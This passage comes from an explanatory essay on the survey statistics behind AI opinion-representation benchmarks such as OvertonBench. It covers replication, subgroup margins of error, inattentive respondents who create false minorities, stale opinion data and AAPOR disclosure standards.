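Gemma did worse than the other models in both studies, but the full study does not clearly replicate the pilot's result. Gemma's low score in the full study came from the PRISM questions, which the pilot did not include, and its score on the political questions was close to average. Its poor result in the pilot may have been due to chance, since the pilot had only ten people per question. It may also have been due to the 15 political questions that the researchers later dropped, or to how the pilot grouped participants. The pilot sorted people into three preset stances (liberal, conservative and neutral), while the full study used clusters of votes. The published results are not enough to separate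 these explanations. Researchers could isolate the effect of sample size by repeatedly drawing ten people per question from the full study's data and checking how often the ranking changes.

The questions are a sample too, so adding participants would not remove all the uncertainty. With only 15 political questions, o4-mini's lead over the average model on unweighted coverage is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), and testing eight models could easily produce one such result by chance. Its lead on weighted coverage is much clearer (p = 0.0001).

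### Thin subgroups and false minorities

Researchers often want to know how a particular group sees an issue, but dividing a sample leaves fewer people in each group. If 20 of the 60 people who answered a question are Democrats and 20 are Republicans, the margin of error on the difference between them is ±31 points, even for random samples. If 12 are under 30, the margin for young people is ±28 points, and a view that 5% of young people hold is more likely than not to be missing from the sample. Dividing the 60 people by two genders, four age bands and three religious categories leaves an average of 2.5 people in each group.

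Combining questions makes some estimates more precise. If a third of OvertonBench's participants are Republicans, about 400 Republicans took part. Researchers could then estimate fairly precisely how well a model represents Republicans on average across all 60 questions, but they could not say much about how well it represents them on a single topic, such as tariffs.

Bias can also be worse in subgroups. In Pew Research Center's comparison, the volunteer samples were off by an average of about 11 points for adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults, while the random panels were off by an average of 3.6 points for the same groups. Much of the error seemed to come from people who answered without reading. Among volunteers under 30, 15% said "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

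Such respondents can create a minority view that hardly exists. If a share f of a sample says "yes" to everything, and a share t of the others sincerely agrees with a statement, the survey will show

f + (1 − f)·t

With f = 15% and t = 2%, the result is almost 17%. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes a possible example. In December 2023, a YouGov poll for *The Economist* found a striking amount of Holocaust denial among Americans aged 18 to 29. A few months later, Pew found very little in a random sample. A benchmark that used the first poll to decide which views an answer should include might have penalized models for omitting a view that very few young people hold.

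OvertonBench is less prone to this error because participants have to write out their view, although they could have a chatbot write it.

### Opinions go out of date

Even an accurate sample describes opinion only at the time of the survey. If opinion on an issue moves by 2 points a year, the newest surveys in OpinionQA, from 2021, are about 10 points out of date in 2026, far more than the ±3 points of random error in a sample of 1,000. A model that matches current opinion could therefore score badly.

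New disputes also appear and old ones fade. DELPHI's questions come from a dataset that Quora released in 2017, so they can't include any controversy that started later. Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues suggest putting an expiration date on every label and keeping the old labels as a record. Repeating a few questions each year would be an easy way to find out which labels have expired. Poole-Dayan and colleagues want benchmarks to follow changes in the range of accepted views. That means recruiting new participants, because a model judge using old ratings would only reproduce the old range.

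### From "these raters" to "US adults"

Pollsters have rules about what they can claim from a sample. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) commits members to claiming no more precision, and generalizing to no broader a population, than their sampling methods justify. Its companion list, *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), requires them to report how they recruited participants, when they collected the data, the exact question wording, and any quotas or weighting. Researchers who use volunteers may report a measure of precision only if they define it and explain the statistical model behind it. If they don't report one, they must say so and explain what this means for their conclusions.

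Earlier AAPOR guidance was stricter and advised against any claim of "representativeness" for volunteer panels (quoted in Langer, 2026). By that standard, Poole-Dayan and colleagues should not call their participants "U.S.-representative". The label is defensible if it means only that the sample matches the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, but many readers will take it to mean that the sample's opinions match too. That reading is even less justified for the pilot, which had the same label but only 100 participants.

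The table suggests wording for different pools, with invented results.

| Pool | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|
| Five employees who guess what the public thinks | "These five annotators expected the question to divide people." |
| Ten experts, or whoever was easy to recruit | "Seven of these ten raters found the answer toxic." |
| 60 volunteers per question, with quotas | "Of 60 US volunteers, balanced by age, gender, ethnicity and party, 36 felt that the answer represented them." |
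| Several thousand volunteers, matched and weighted | "We estimate that about 60% of US adults agree, assuming that volunteers think like other adults with the same traits." |
| 1,000 people from a random sample, weighted | "About 60% of US adults agreed in March 2026, with a margin of sampling error of about 3 points or slightly more." |
| Answers that a language model generated | "The model predicts that 60% of US adults would agree." |

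AAPOR's code does not allow the words "poll" or "survey" for data like those in the last row, because they imply that people answered.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that, after 2022, developers of major models almost stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training. Some developers' training data therefore would not support even a claim limited to "these raters", because a reader could not tell who the raters were.

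The phrase "US adults" also needs care, because most people who receive a random invitation to a survey ignore it, and the usual margin of error leaves out any difference between them and the people who accept. Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to report a total margin of error that includes problems like this. According to Chooi, allowing for any possible opinions among the people who did not respond widened one poll's margin from about 3 points to about 49. That is close to a worst case, and Pew's average error of 2.6 points suggests that good random panels usually do far better. "About 60% of US adults" fairly describes such a panel's result as long as the date, the question and the response rate appear with it.
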